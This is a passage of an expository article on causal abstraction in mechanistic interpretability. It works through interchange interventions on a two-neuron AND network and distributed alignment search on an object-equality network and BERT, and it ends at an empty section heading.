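# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions as evidence about a network's own computation

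## Networks and environments as separate causal systems

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated system. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs, use it to test their explanations. They write down a small causal model with meaningful variables, guess which part of the network corresponds to each variable, and then change that part while the network is running. They usually do this with an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the network's internal state for one input with the state of the same part for another input. The explanation passes the test if the output consistently changes as the causal model predicts.

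When a network passes an interchange intervention test, the researcher has learned something causal, because the test involves intervening and observing the effects. But most networks deal with some subject matter, such as hospital patients or the weather, and the small causal model used in the test usually takes its variable names from that subject. A variable named "infection" might stand for a pattern of numbers inside the network or for bacteria inside a patient, so the researcher still has to specify what the test showed and about which system.

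### Causal models, seeing and doing

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) formally defines a structural causal model. The model has a set U of background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and a set V of variables that the model accounts for. A function computes each variable in V from its parents (its direct causes in V) and some of the background variables. All randomness comes from a probability distribution over U, so the values of U determine the values of V.

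The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). Every other variable is 0 or 1. If someone connects the gas, turns the knob to 3, presses the igniter and puts the meat on, the meat comes out well done.

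An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x regardless of its usual causes. In the model, this means replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving every other equation unchanged. For example, a cook could carry out do(Flame = 1) by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match. The gas level stays at 3, because nothing upstream of the flame has changed, and the meat comes out rare.

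By contrast, a cook who merely sees a flame of 1 on a grill with the gas connected and the igniter pressed can conclude that the gas level is 1 and the knob is on low, because these equations allow no other way to get such a flame. The flame has the same value when it is forced to 1, but the right conclusion about the gas is different. We can infer both the causes and the effects of a value we see, whereas forcing a value disconnects it from its causes and changes only its effects.

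The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. Observational questions are about seeing, P(y | x), such as what we can infer about a disease from a symptom. Interventional questions are about doing, P(y | do(x)), such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. Counterfactual questions are about imagining what would have happened otherwise, given what did happen, such as whether my headache would have gone away without the aspirin I took. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds. But Pearl wrote in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that observational data alone cannot settle interventional questions, and Bareinboim and colleagues proved this for almost all causal models.

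Every structural causal model has facts on all three of these levels, including one that exists only on a computer, because the definitions don't require a model to describe the outside world. People mostly bring up the levels when they talk about the outside world, though. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), for example, presents them as three regimes of reasoning about an environment.

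### The network, the environment and the high-level model

A trained neural network is itself a structural causal model. Its variables are its activations, the numbers its units compute when it processes an input. Each activation is directly caused by the activations that feed into it, typically through a weighted sum followed by a fixed nonlinear function, with weights set by training. The computation has no noise, so the input determines every activation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls networks "completely closed and controlled systems". The description is fair, because anyone who has the weights can read any activation, overwrite it, run the rest of the computation, and repeat the process on the same input.

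Researchers can observe a counterfactual in a network by running it one more time, which is possible in almost no other science. A doctor cannot watch the same patient both take an aspirin and not take it, so counterfactuals in medicine are always inferred. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) contrasts networks with weather, brains and economies, where researchers can neither measure nor manipulate the small parts with anything like this precision.

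The environment is a second causal system, the process outside the network that produced its data or that its outputs act on. It has its own variables and mechanisms, and usually nobody has a list of them. Bareinboim and colleagues treat this as the starting point of causal inference, in which the mechanisms exist and generate data but the scientist sees only the data. They mention molecular biology and Newtonian mechanics as exceptions, but they think a full specification of the mechanisms is close to hopeless where people are part of the process.

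Intervening on an environment also requires a physical action. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) describe a room with two light bulbs and a window, where the experimenter cannot reach the light switch and there are no curtains. The experimenter can take out a bulb, so "set bulb 1 to dark" is an available intervention. "Set the room to dark" is not, at least during the day. They therefore include the list of allowed interventions in the model, and ask that each one correspond to something a person could do, at least hypothetically, in the physical room.

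The high-level model is a third object, a small causal model that a researcher proposes as a description of the network's computation. On its own it is only a set of equations. It describes a network or an environment once someone states what its variables stand for.

A network could be trained on thousands of records from the gas grill to predict how well the meat is done from the gas connection, the knob, the igniter and whether there is meat on the grill. The three grill equations could be a high-level model of this network. "Flame" would then name a pattern of activations, and a researcher would test the model by overwriting that pattern and checking whether the predicted doneness changed to match. The same equations could also be a model of the grill, where "Flame" means fire and the researcher would use kerosene to intervene on it. These two experiments can have different results. For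 example, the network might multiply its four inputs together in one step, with no internal counterpart of the flame. It would still predict every record correctly, but the equations would be right about the grill and wrong about the network. Equations can also be right about the network and wrong about the environment, which is easier to miss because the researcher has the network at hand.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, distinguish two uses of causal abstraction. When scientists study climate or the brain, the detailed model approximates a ground truth that they cannot access. In interpretability, the detailed model is a network trained for a task "which may or may not be explicitly causal". The network is perfectly known and does not approximate anything. The mathematics is the same in both uses, which helps explain why it is easy to mistake a result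 about a network for a result about the world.

### From probing to intervening

Before interpretability researchers used interventions, a common tool was the probe, a separate classifier that learns to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. On the philosophical accounts they draw on, an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that matters to the task, and could misrepresent the feature.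 Probing bears on the first condition. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues built a simple network in which a probe succeeds on information that, by construction, has no effect on the output.

In Pearl's terms, a probe estimates P(property | activation), an observational fact about the network. It seems odd to stop there when interventions on a network are so easy to run. The probe also learns during its own training, so part of its success may not be due to the network. *Latent Causal Probing* (2024) addresses this with an explicit causal model of the data and a control for the probe's contribution, and finds strong evidence that language models pick up hidden variables, such as the intermediate states behind a sequence of actions, from text alone. This is better evidence that the information is present, but showing that the network uses it still requires an intervention.

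The simplest intervention is ablation, which means switching units off and seeing what the network can no longer do. Ablation shows that a unit matters but reveals little about what it does, and the results are hard to interpret because networks tend to spread one concept over many units and use one unit for several concepts. A more selective method, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020, trains a linear probe for a concept, removes the information the probe used from the activations, and repeats this until linear probes can no longer detect the concept. If the network's performance then drops, the network was probably using the concept. Interchange interventions go further by inserting a state taken from another input. For example, a researcher can record a component's state while the network completes "The capital of France is" and insert it while the network completes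 "The capital of Germany is". If the network now answers "Paris", that component carries information that the network uses for the answer.

A researcher can predict the particular output that an interchange intervention will produce, and the result can show that the prediction was wrong. Causal abstraction derives these predictions from the high-level model.

### The commuting condition

The theory needs two translations. One, written τ, turns a complete state of the detailed system into a state of the high-level model. The other, written ω, turns interventions on the detailed system into interventions on the high-level model. The high-level model is an abstraction of the detailed system if, for every allowed intervention i,

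τ(outcome of i in the detailed system) = outcome of ω(i) in the high-level model.

Intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening, so the two operations commute. Almost everything else in the theory concerns which translations and interventions to allow.

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the condition in 2017 for models with noise, where the outcomes on both sides are probability distributions. Their motivating example is a model that fails it. Medical researchers once took total cholesterol to be a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that changed it contradicted each other. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. Suppose one diet adds ten units of LDL and another adds ten units of HDL. When the diets are translated into the high-level model first, both become the same intervention, "raise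 total cholesterol by ten", for which the model can give only one prediction. But intervening before translating gives different outcomes for the two groups of patients. Because the order changes the result, no choice of equation for total cholesterol can make the model satisfy the condition.

Combining variables works when they are suitably interchangeable. For example, if many causes affect many effects linearly, and each cause has the same total influence on the effects, a model with only the average cause and the average effect satisfies the condition exactly. LDL and HDL do not meet the requirement of equal influence.

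Rubenstein and colleagues left the choice of ω fairly free. Every high-level intervention must have at least one detailed counterpart, and adding an intervention at the detailed level must never amount to undoing one at the high level. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that this is too permissive. One of their examples has two models with the same two binary variables. In the first, X₁ causes X₂, which copies its value. In the second, neither variable affects the other. The only interventions allowed are those on X₁ in the first model and those that set both variables to the same value in the second. ω matches "set X₁ to 1" with "set both to 1", and likewise for 0. Every allowed intervention then has the same outcome in both models, because the interventions in the second model directly give X₂ the value that X₁ would cause it to have in the first. Each model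 therefore counts as an abstraction of the other, even though X₁ causes X₂ in only one of them.

They fix this by making τ determine ω. If the states translate one to one, then "set X₁ to 1" has to translate to "set X₁ to 1", and the example no longer works because X₂ does not depend on X₁ in the second model. They also required the models to match under every distribution of the background variables, since a particular distribution can also hide a difference. They expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful version in practice. It sorts the detailed variables into non-overlapping clusters, one for each high-level variable, with a leftover cluster for whatever the high-level model ignores. In their election example, 99 voters form three blocs of 33, and the high-level model keeps only each bloc's vote total. Forcing all 33 votes in a bloc has a high-level counterpart, but forcing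 a single vote does not, since the total still depends on the other 32.

Exact equality is a strict standard for a trained network. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) relaxed it by measuring the largest difference between the two outcomes across interventions. Work on networks now mostly uses a less strict measure, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output equals the high-level model's prediction. Because IIA is an average, it can be high even if the two never match on some kinds of input. A worst-case measure would reveal that failure.

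Geiger and colleagues applied causal abstraction to neural networks in 2021, using interchange interventions as their experiments. Their main case used a dataset of sentence pairs, where a network must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". They trained a classifier based on BERT, a pretrained language model, and a smaller recurrent network, which is an older design. Both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but on the hardest test set the BERT classifier reached 88% accuracy and the recurrent network 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT classifier partly realised the causal structure of a logical algorithm that works up a tree of phrases, and that the recurrent network did not.

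That algorithm had also labelled the data, so the high-level models in this study, which were simplified variants of it, described the environment as well as (in part) the network. The interventions established only the finding about the network. The researchers knew how the environment worked because the dataset's creators had written it.

Geiger and colleagues (2025) widened the class of interventions. Constructive abstraction needs separate clusters of units, but networks often spread several quantities over the same units, so setting whole units to new values disturbs all of those quantities at once. They therefore allowed edits that depend on what a variable's value would otherwise have been. For example, changing the tens digit of a stored number to 7 turns 352 into 372 and 418 into 478. This edit is also an ordinary intervention on a different variable, the tens digit. In a network,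 an alignment map makes this change of variables. It is an invertible function that re-expresses activations so that separate parts can be matched to high-level variables.

The paper also explains how a pattern of activations gets its high-level meaning in these experiments. The researcher runs an input through the network and records the state of the part under study, then runs the same input through the high-level model and records the value of the matching variable. The state then counts as having that value. In the imagined grill network, a pattern would count as "Flame = 2" because it arises on inputs for which the three equations give a flame of 2. The procedure requires only a network, the equations and a set of inputs, so the researcher can carry it out without operating a real grill.

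## A two-neuron network that computes AND

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain interchange interventions with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 (false) or 1 (true). Two hidden units combine them, and the output adds the hidden units together and subtracts a constant:

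- h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°
- h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°
- output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output means true and any other output means false. With cos 20° ≈ 0.940 and sin 20° ≈ 0.342, the four possible inputs give these values:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.800 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.342 | 0.940 | −1.202 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.940 | 0.342 | −0.518 | false |
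| (1, 1) | 0.598 | 1.282 | 0.079 | true |

The network answers true only when both inputs are true, so it computes AND without error.

In the high-level model, the variable V₁ copies the first input, V₂ copies the second, and the output is V₃ = V₁ ∧ V₂ (true only when both are true). If this model describes the network's computation, some part of the hidden layer should play the role of V₁ and another part the role of V₂. The obvious guess is that h₁ plays the role of V₁ and h₂ the role of V₂, because x₁ has the larger weight in h₁ and x₂ the larger weight in h₂.

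### Swapping one hidden unit

A guess of this kind is called an alignment. For each high-level variable X, it specifies a set of network variables Π_X and a function τ_X that translates their values into values of X. The sets must not overlap. The translations for the inputs and the output come from how people use the network (an input of 1 and a positive output both mean true), so the researcher has to guess only the sets for the variables in between. Here the set for V₁ is {h₁} and the set for V₂ is {h₂}.

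Let N be the network and A the high-level model. Write Z(s) for the value that a part Z of the network takes on input s, and N(b; do(Z = z)) for the network's answer on input b when someone forces Z to the value z. For a base input b and a source input s, the interchange intervention on Z gives the answer

N(b; do(Z = Z(s))).

If Z is aligned with X, the high-level model predicts A(b; do(X = X(s))). Interchange intervention accuracy over a set D of base-source pairs is then

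IIA = (number of pairs in D where N(b; do(Z = Z(s))) = A(b; do(X = X(s)))) / (number of pairs in D).

With four inputs and one source per experiment, there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs.

When the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), V₁ is true on the source and V₂ is true on the base, so the high-level model's prediction is true. In the network, h₁ is 0.598 on the source and h₂ is 0.940 on the base. Putting the source value of h₁ into the base run gives an output of 0.598 + 0.940 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is false. The prediction is wrong, so the high-level model is not an abstraction of the network under this alignment.

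The next table shows the network's output for every pair when h₁ comes from the source and h₂ from the base. T marks the pairs for which the high-level model predicts true. It predicts false for the rest.

| Base | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1.80 | −2.14 | −0.86 | −1.20 |
| (0, 1) | −0.86 | −1.20 | 0.08 T | −0.26 T |
| (1, 0) | −1.46 | −1.80 | −0.52 | −0.86 |
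| (1, 1) | −0.52 | −0.86 | 0.42 T | 0.08 T |

The outputs marked T should be positive and the rest negative. Only the pair calculated above has the wrong sign, so IIA is 15/16, or about 94%. Swapping h₂ instead gives the same numbers with base and source exchanged, so it also fails on one pair.

Some algebra explains why there is exactly one. After the swap, the output is

0.940(s₁ + b₂) + 0.342(b₁ − s₂) − 1.8,

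where s₁ and s₂ are the source's two arguments and b₁ and b₂ are the base's. The high-level model says that only s₁ and b₂ should matter. But h₁ also contains some of the second argument, and h₂ some of the first, so the swap brings along s₂ and leaves b₁ behind. This leakage can move the output by at most 0.342. When s₁ and b₂ are both 1, the output is 0.079 without any leakage, so it becomes negative only if b₁ = 0 and s₂ = 1. When at least one of s₁ and b₂ is 0, the output is at most −0.518 even with the leakage at its highest.

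An IIA of 94% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a network that always answered false would score 75%. The high-level model predicts false for 12 of the 16 pairs. The swap should change the answer for only four pairs: base (0, 1) with sources (1, 0) and (1, 1), and base (1, 1) with sources (0, 0) and (0, 1). The network gets three of these right. Another four pairs use the same input as base and source, so the swap changes nothing and they test only ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues pointed out in 2025.

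Which pairs fail is also informative. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use the results for individual pairs to divide the inputs into a region where the high-level model works well and one where it does not, and then examine what distinguishes them. In the AND network, the one failure has the smallest margin and the most harmful leakage, which suggests that h₁ is nearly the right place to look but also contains something else.

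### Rotating the hidden state

The two formulas for h₁ and h₂ rotate the point (x₁, x₂) by 20° about the origin. Rotating the hidden state back by 20° gives two new coordinates:

- y₁ = h₁ cos 20° + h₂ sin 20° = x₁
- y₂ = −h₁ sin 20° + h₂ cos 20° = x₂

The mixed terms cancel, so each new coordinate equals one input. The network's weights and outputs stay the same. The rotation is an alignment map, and the new guess is that y₁ is V₁ and y₂ is V₂.

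To perform an interchange intervention on y₁, the researcher rotates the hidden states for the base and the source, replaces the base's y₁ with the source's, and rotates the result back before the network computes its output. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), the rotated states are (0, 1) and (1, 1), and replacing y₁ gives (1, 1). Rotating this back gives h₁ = 0.598 and h₂ = 1.282, so the output is 0.079 and the answer is true, as predicted.

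The other 15 pairs need no separate calculation, because a swap always produces the rotated state (s₁, b₂), which is the state for the ordinary input (s₁, b₂). The network therefore outputs s₁ ∧ b₂, as the high-level model predicts, so IIA is 16/16.

So a failure under one alignment doesn't show that the network lacks the proposed structure. Geiger and colleagues call the negative conclusion from the h₁ test spurious, because they had chosen the coordinates arbitrarily. To show that a network does not implement a model, a researcher has to search many alignments, and can then rule out only the kinds the search covered.

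Correct behaviour doesn't establish the structure either. A network with only one hidden unit, h = x₁ + x₂, and output h − 1.5 also computes AND perfectly. But its hidden layer is a single number, the sum of the arguments, with no separate place for each. Any swap therefore replaces the whole layer, and the output depends only on the source. For example, the source (1, 1) makes the network output true even when the base's second argument is false. IIA for V₁ is 12/16, and no invertible re-expression of the hidden layer can raise it, because the result is still a single number.

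More than one alignment can also pass. If the constant in the original network were 1.5 instead of 1.8, the network would still compute AND, and the failing pair would give 0.598 + 0.940 − 1.5 = 0.04, which counts as true. All 16 swaps of h₁ and all 16 swaps of y₁ would then agree with the high-level model. The hidden units would be as mixed as before, but the leakage would be too small to change any answer. Passing on h₁ would show that h₁ works as the first argument for this output, but not that h₁ contains nothing else.

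Because y₁ and y₂ equal the inputs, the successful alignment in this network shows only that the hidden layer holds a rotated copy of the inputs and that the output step combines them. The example is useful because everything about it is known, including why the first alignment fails.

### Values that no input produces

The two alignments also differ in the hidden states their swaps create. Each of the four inputs gives a different value of h₁ and a different value of h₂. So in the 12 of 16 pairs where base and source differ, swapping h₁ combines values of h₁ and h₂ that no input produces together. Swapping y₁ always gives a state that some input produces.

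Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping single coordinates will eventually create unnatural states unless the natural states fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. In the AND network, the four natural states are the corners of a square tilted by 20°, and the rotation aligns its sides with the axes.

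Here, 11 of the 12 unnatural states still give the predicted answer. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 0), for example, the hidden state is (0.940, 0.940), which no input produces. It differs from the natural state for (1, 1) by +0.342 in h₁ and −0.342 in h₂. The output depends only on the sum of h₁ and h₂, so the differences cancel and the output is 0.079, the same as for (1, 1). Grant and colleagues count such differences as harmless because they don't affect the rest of the computation. Harmful differences activate pathways that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs, so an intervention can give the expected answer through those pathways instead of the usual ones.

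Exact abstraction requires much more than agreement on swaps. In the 2023 definition from Geiger and colleagues, the commuting condition must hold for every input and every intervention on the network. One of their examples sets h₁ to 1.34, a value that does not occur on any of the four inputs. Beckers and Halpern's strong form of abstraction also requires every intervention on the high-level model to be available.

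Even the rotated alignment fails if interventions can set y₁ to any value. In the rotated coordinates, the output is 1.282y₁ + 0.598y₂ − 1.8. Setting y₁ to 2 makes the output 0.76 when the second argument is false and 1.36 when it is true, so the network answers true either way. No value of V₁ has this effect in the high-level model, because the answer depends on V₂ when V₁ is true and is always false when V₁ is false. Values of y₁ between about 0.94 and 1.40 behave like true, lower values behave like false, and higher values, such as 2, behave like neither.

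The 2023 paper nevertheless calls the high-level model a perfect abstraction of this network, which is right if y₁ only takes values that inputs produce. Geiger and colleagues made this limit explicit in 2025 by leaving the translation undefined for all other values, whereas Beckers and Halpern require a translation for every value. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls the weaker version input-restricted abstraction and describes it as the version that practitioners typically use. It allows only values that the network computes on some input, possibly during another intervention of the same kind. More recent papers also take this approach. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a language model does addition, defines abstraction over a dataset of input pairs, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explicitly relaxes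 the exact requirement to swaps between inputs.

There are good reasons to test only activation values that inputs produce. Activations can take a practically unlimited number of values, so nobody can test them all. A value that no input produces also has no high-level meaning, because there is no input to match it with a value in the high-level model. And researchers mostly want to explain what a network does with inputs it could receive.

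However, passing doesn't show how the network behaves under interventions outside that range. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply an internal feature by up to 15. The AND network stops behaving like AND when y₁ doubles from 1 to 2.

Restricting the values also doesn't guarantee natural states, as the swaps of h₁ show. To study how often this matters, Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in pretrained language models and developed a test that detects when a successful intervention relies on one. Measuring how far the altered state was from natural states worked poorly, and on one task it was worse than chance for every model. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units operating outside their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes in one subject-verb agreement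 experiment depended on such activity. A high IIA in a large network may therefore need a further check, which is unnecessary for the AND network because every part of that network is visible.

### Whether neurons are the right units

The h₁ test failed because it assumed that each high-level variable has its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues trace the alternative, in which concepts share neurons, to work by Paul Smolensky and others in the 1980s. Sutter, Minder and colleagues distinguish three hypotheses about where a network stores information: in separate neurons, in directions or flat subspaces that may cut across neurons, or in curved regions that no rotation can straighten. Choosing an alignment map commits the researcher to one of these hypotheses. Leaving the activations as they are assumes separate neurons, a rotation assumes directions, and a nonlinear map allows for curved regions.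 If there is no limit on the map, however, the test becomes trivial to pass.

Because the AND network is linear, nothing in it favours its neurons over any other pair of directions. Someone could build the rotation into the weights and get a network with hidden units y₁ and y₂ and identical outputs. Most networks apply a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which makes their neurons special because rotating the units before applying the function would generally change the result.

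Researchers disagree about how much real neurons mix concepts, and several pieces of work from 2026 favour neurons as units of description. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in the MLP layers of language models (the layers that apply such a function to each unit) give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into simpler features. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that the field had misread its best-known examples of neurons with unrelated roles. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.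 The AND network may be unusual by that measure, because on the input (1, 1) the unit h₁ has a value of 0.598 that combines both arguments, which is something like contributing two concepts at once.

An explanation in terms of neurons can still be long even if each neuron is easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that neurons are sparse and predictable units of computation. Its tests included a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer divides its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, and leaving one always-active expert untouched, raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed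 to stay within the same rise in error. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons per token. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

These findings are about MLP neurons, but many interchange interventions on language models target the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. No nonlinear function acts on each of the stream's coordinates separately, as one does in an MLP layer, so there is less reason to expect a concept to line up with a single coordinate. The AND network's weights show the right rotation directly. For larger networks, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation by gradient descent.

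## A network that compares two pairs of objects

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network beforehand, and there are too many candidates to try one by one. There are about 600 million ways to choose which 16 of a layer's 32 neurons should stand for a variable, and that doesn't include directions that combine neurons. DAS turns the search into an optimisation problem. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues tried it on a small network that compares two pairs of objects and on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another.

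### How DAS learns a rotation

The researcher begins with a trained network N and a high-level model A that solves the same task, and changes neither of them during the search. They pick a place in the network, such as the output of one layer, and decide how many dimensions each high-level variable gets there. DAS then learns an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates (and possibly reflects) the activations at that place without stretching them. A training step works like this:

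1. Draw a base input b and a source input s, and choose a high-level variable X to swap.
2. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the activations at the chosen place with R.
3. Replace the base's coordinates for X with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish its computation.
4. Work out the high-level model's answer for the same swap, A(b; do(X = X(s))).
5. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the network gives this answer a higher probability.

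After many thousands of these steps, the researcher measures IIA, preferably on new pairs, as Grant and colleagues do.

A step can also swap several variables, each from its own source. Let h(b) be the activations at the chosen place for the base, and h(s₁), …, h(sₖ) the activations for the sources. The matrix Pⱼ keeps the coordinates of variable j and sets the others to zero, and P₀ keeps all the coordinates that should stay as they are in the base. The new activations are

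h′ = R⁻¹(P₀R h(b) + P₁R h(s₁) + … + PₖR h(sₖ)).

With one variable, P₀ is the identity matrix minus P₁, and the formula simplifies to

h′ = h(b) + R⁻¹P₁R(h(s) − h(b)).

The swap takes the difference between the source and base activations and adds only the part in X's subspace to the base activations. How R arranges the remaining directions doesn't affect the result, so a two-dimensional variable in a layer of 512 units requires learning roughly 512 × 2 numbers instead of 512 × 512.

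Let y* be the high-level model's answer for a swap, and p(y*) the probability that the network gives this answer after the swap. The loss is the cross-entropy,

Loss(R) = −Σ log p(y*),

summed over the training examples.

IIA would be a poor objective for gradient descent because it changes only when an answer flips. The one failed swap of h₁ in the AND network gave an output of −0.26 instead of a positive one. Rotating by 10°, half of the necessary 20°, raises this output to −0.06. The answer is still false and IIA is still 15/16, but the loss on this pair is lower, so gradient descent can use it. The output becomes positive at about 14°.

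The high-level model provides all the target answers, so the loss compares the network only with that model. The 2023 paper lists "a partial or complete causal graph of the data generation process" among the method's prerequisites, and the researcher has to supply it. If the graph gives the right answer for every input but is wrong about how the environment produced the data, the mistake has no effect on the loss or on IIA.

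### Three explanations of the same behaviour

The small network's task was hierarchical equality, which psychologists have long used to test relational reasoning. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the right answer is the truth value of

(w = x) = (y = z).

The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does, so AABB and ABCD are true and ABCC is false. Each object is a random vector, and the network has three layers of 16 or 32 units with the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. After training on 1.92 million examples, the network answered correctly every time, even for objects it had never received.

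Geiger and colleagues compared three high-level models. The two-equality model works out whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the results. The left-equality model has a variable only for w = x and leaves everything else to the final step. The first-object model stores which object w is and does all the comparing at the end. All three solve the task perfectly, so the network's accuracy isn't evidence for one over the others.

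Interchange interventions can distinguish between explanations of how the network computes its answer. Geiger's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* gives an example with the base BBCD and the source ABCC. The base's answer is false because only its first pair matches. In the source, w = x is false. Copying that value into the base means neither pair counts as matching, so the answer becomes true. The base ABCD and the source EEFG can separate the explanations. Copying the value of w = x makes the first pair count as matching, so the predicted answer is false. Copying only the first object gives EBCD, where neither pair matches, so the predicted answer is true.

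The table shows each layer's best IIA across several layer and subspace sizes. The labels were balanced, so guessing would score about 50%.

| High-level model and search | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equalities, DAS | 100% | 67% | 53% |
| Left equality, DAS | 99% | 65% | 50% |
| First object, DAS | 52% | 55% | 52% |
| Two equalities, brute-force search over neurons | 60% | 56% | 52% |
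| Two equalities, neurons closest to the DAS rotation | 73% | 56% | 48% |

The network has therefore compared the objects within each pair by the end of its first layer. Geiger's tutorial includes a hand-built network that shows how one layer can do this. Its first layer computes max(w − x, 0) and max(x − w, 0) at each position in the two objects' vectors. These values are all zero if the objects are the same, and at least one is positive if they differ. Different objects can produce many different internal states, but the later layers treat all of these states alike. Each comparison has its own neurons in the hand-built network, so no rotation is necessary. The trained network mixed the comparisons across neurons, and the neuron-based searches mostly missed them. The brute-force search tried only blocks of adjacent neurons, which is probably why it did worse than selecting the neurons closest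 to the learned rotation.

We would expect scores near 50% in layer 3 if only the final answer remained there. A swap could then produce only the base's ordinary answer or the source's, and each matches the high-level prediction half the time.

In the 16-unit network, IIA for the two-equality model rose with the number of dimensions per variable, from 88% with one to 97% with two and 100% with eight, at which point the two variables fill the whole layer. The left-equality model reached only 90% with eight dimensions. An alignment that works for both equalities includes one that works for the left, so the search for the left equality alone must have stopped at a worse rotation than the best available. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the search's starting point matters, and they report the best of three runs.

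These scores are for the data that DAS trained on, but the rotation could hardly have memorised the examples. A rotation of 16 dimensions has only 120 free angles, and there were 640,000 training examples.

### Random networks and split variables

DAS might also succeed by exploiting accidental structure. To check this, Geiger and colleagues ran it on networks with random weights, which answer the equality task at chance. DAS couldn't raise IIA at all in small networks, but IIA rose as they widened the hidden layer to orders of magnitude more than the 16 input dimensions. They conclude that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. That is reassuring for layers of 16 or 32 units, but a wide enough random layer contains some directions that happen to change the output in the required way. An IIA for a large network therefore needs to be compared with the IIA of a random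 network of the same size.

Their other control tests whether the subspace for w = x contains the identities of w and x. If it held them separately and a later layer compared them, swapping the whole subspace would still bring over the source's equality, and IIA would be just as high. So they kept the learned rotation fixed and trained a second one inside the subspace, looking for a half that would act as the identity of w. The result was 50% to 51%, no better than guessing. They take this as evidence that the network stores the relation without the objects. Strictly, it rules out only identities that a rotation can isolate in that half of the subspace. Sutter and colleagues later repeated the equality task with non-linear maps.

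The second rotation did find something in the language model, BERT, which Geiger and colleagues had fine-tuned on pairs of sentences that differ in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. About half the pairs contain a negation, which reverses the relation, so "not playing sitars" doesn't entail "not playing instruments". A natural high-level model has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether there is a negation. BERT solved the task perfectly, and DAS found a subspace in its ninth layer that acted as the entailment variable with an IIA of 100%. The closest neuron-based alignment scored about 50%.

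But half of that subspace also worked as the identity of the word in the second sentence, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. According to the paper, the subspace is a "data structure" containing both words, not a stored judgement about them. Swapping the whole subspace still gives the output expected for an entailment variable, because later layers can compare the source's words and arrive at the source's relation. So even a perfect IIA for an entailment variable doesn't show that the network has already worked out the entailment at that point.

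The BERT figures warrant more caution than those for the equality network. They also come from training data, and a rotation of BERT's 768 dimensions has up to 294,528 free angles, while there were only 10,000 to 24,000 training examples. The replacement word was always more general or more specific than the word in the first sentence, so a subspace that encoded only how general a word is might pass many of the same tests as one that encoded which word it is.

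### Checking a price against a range

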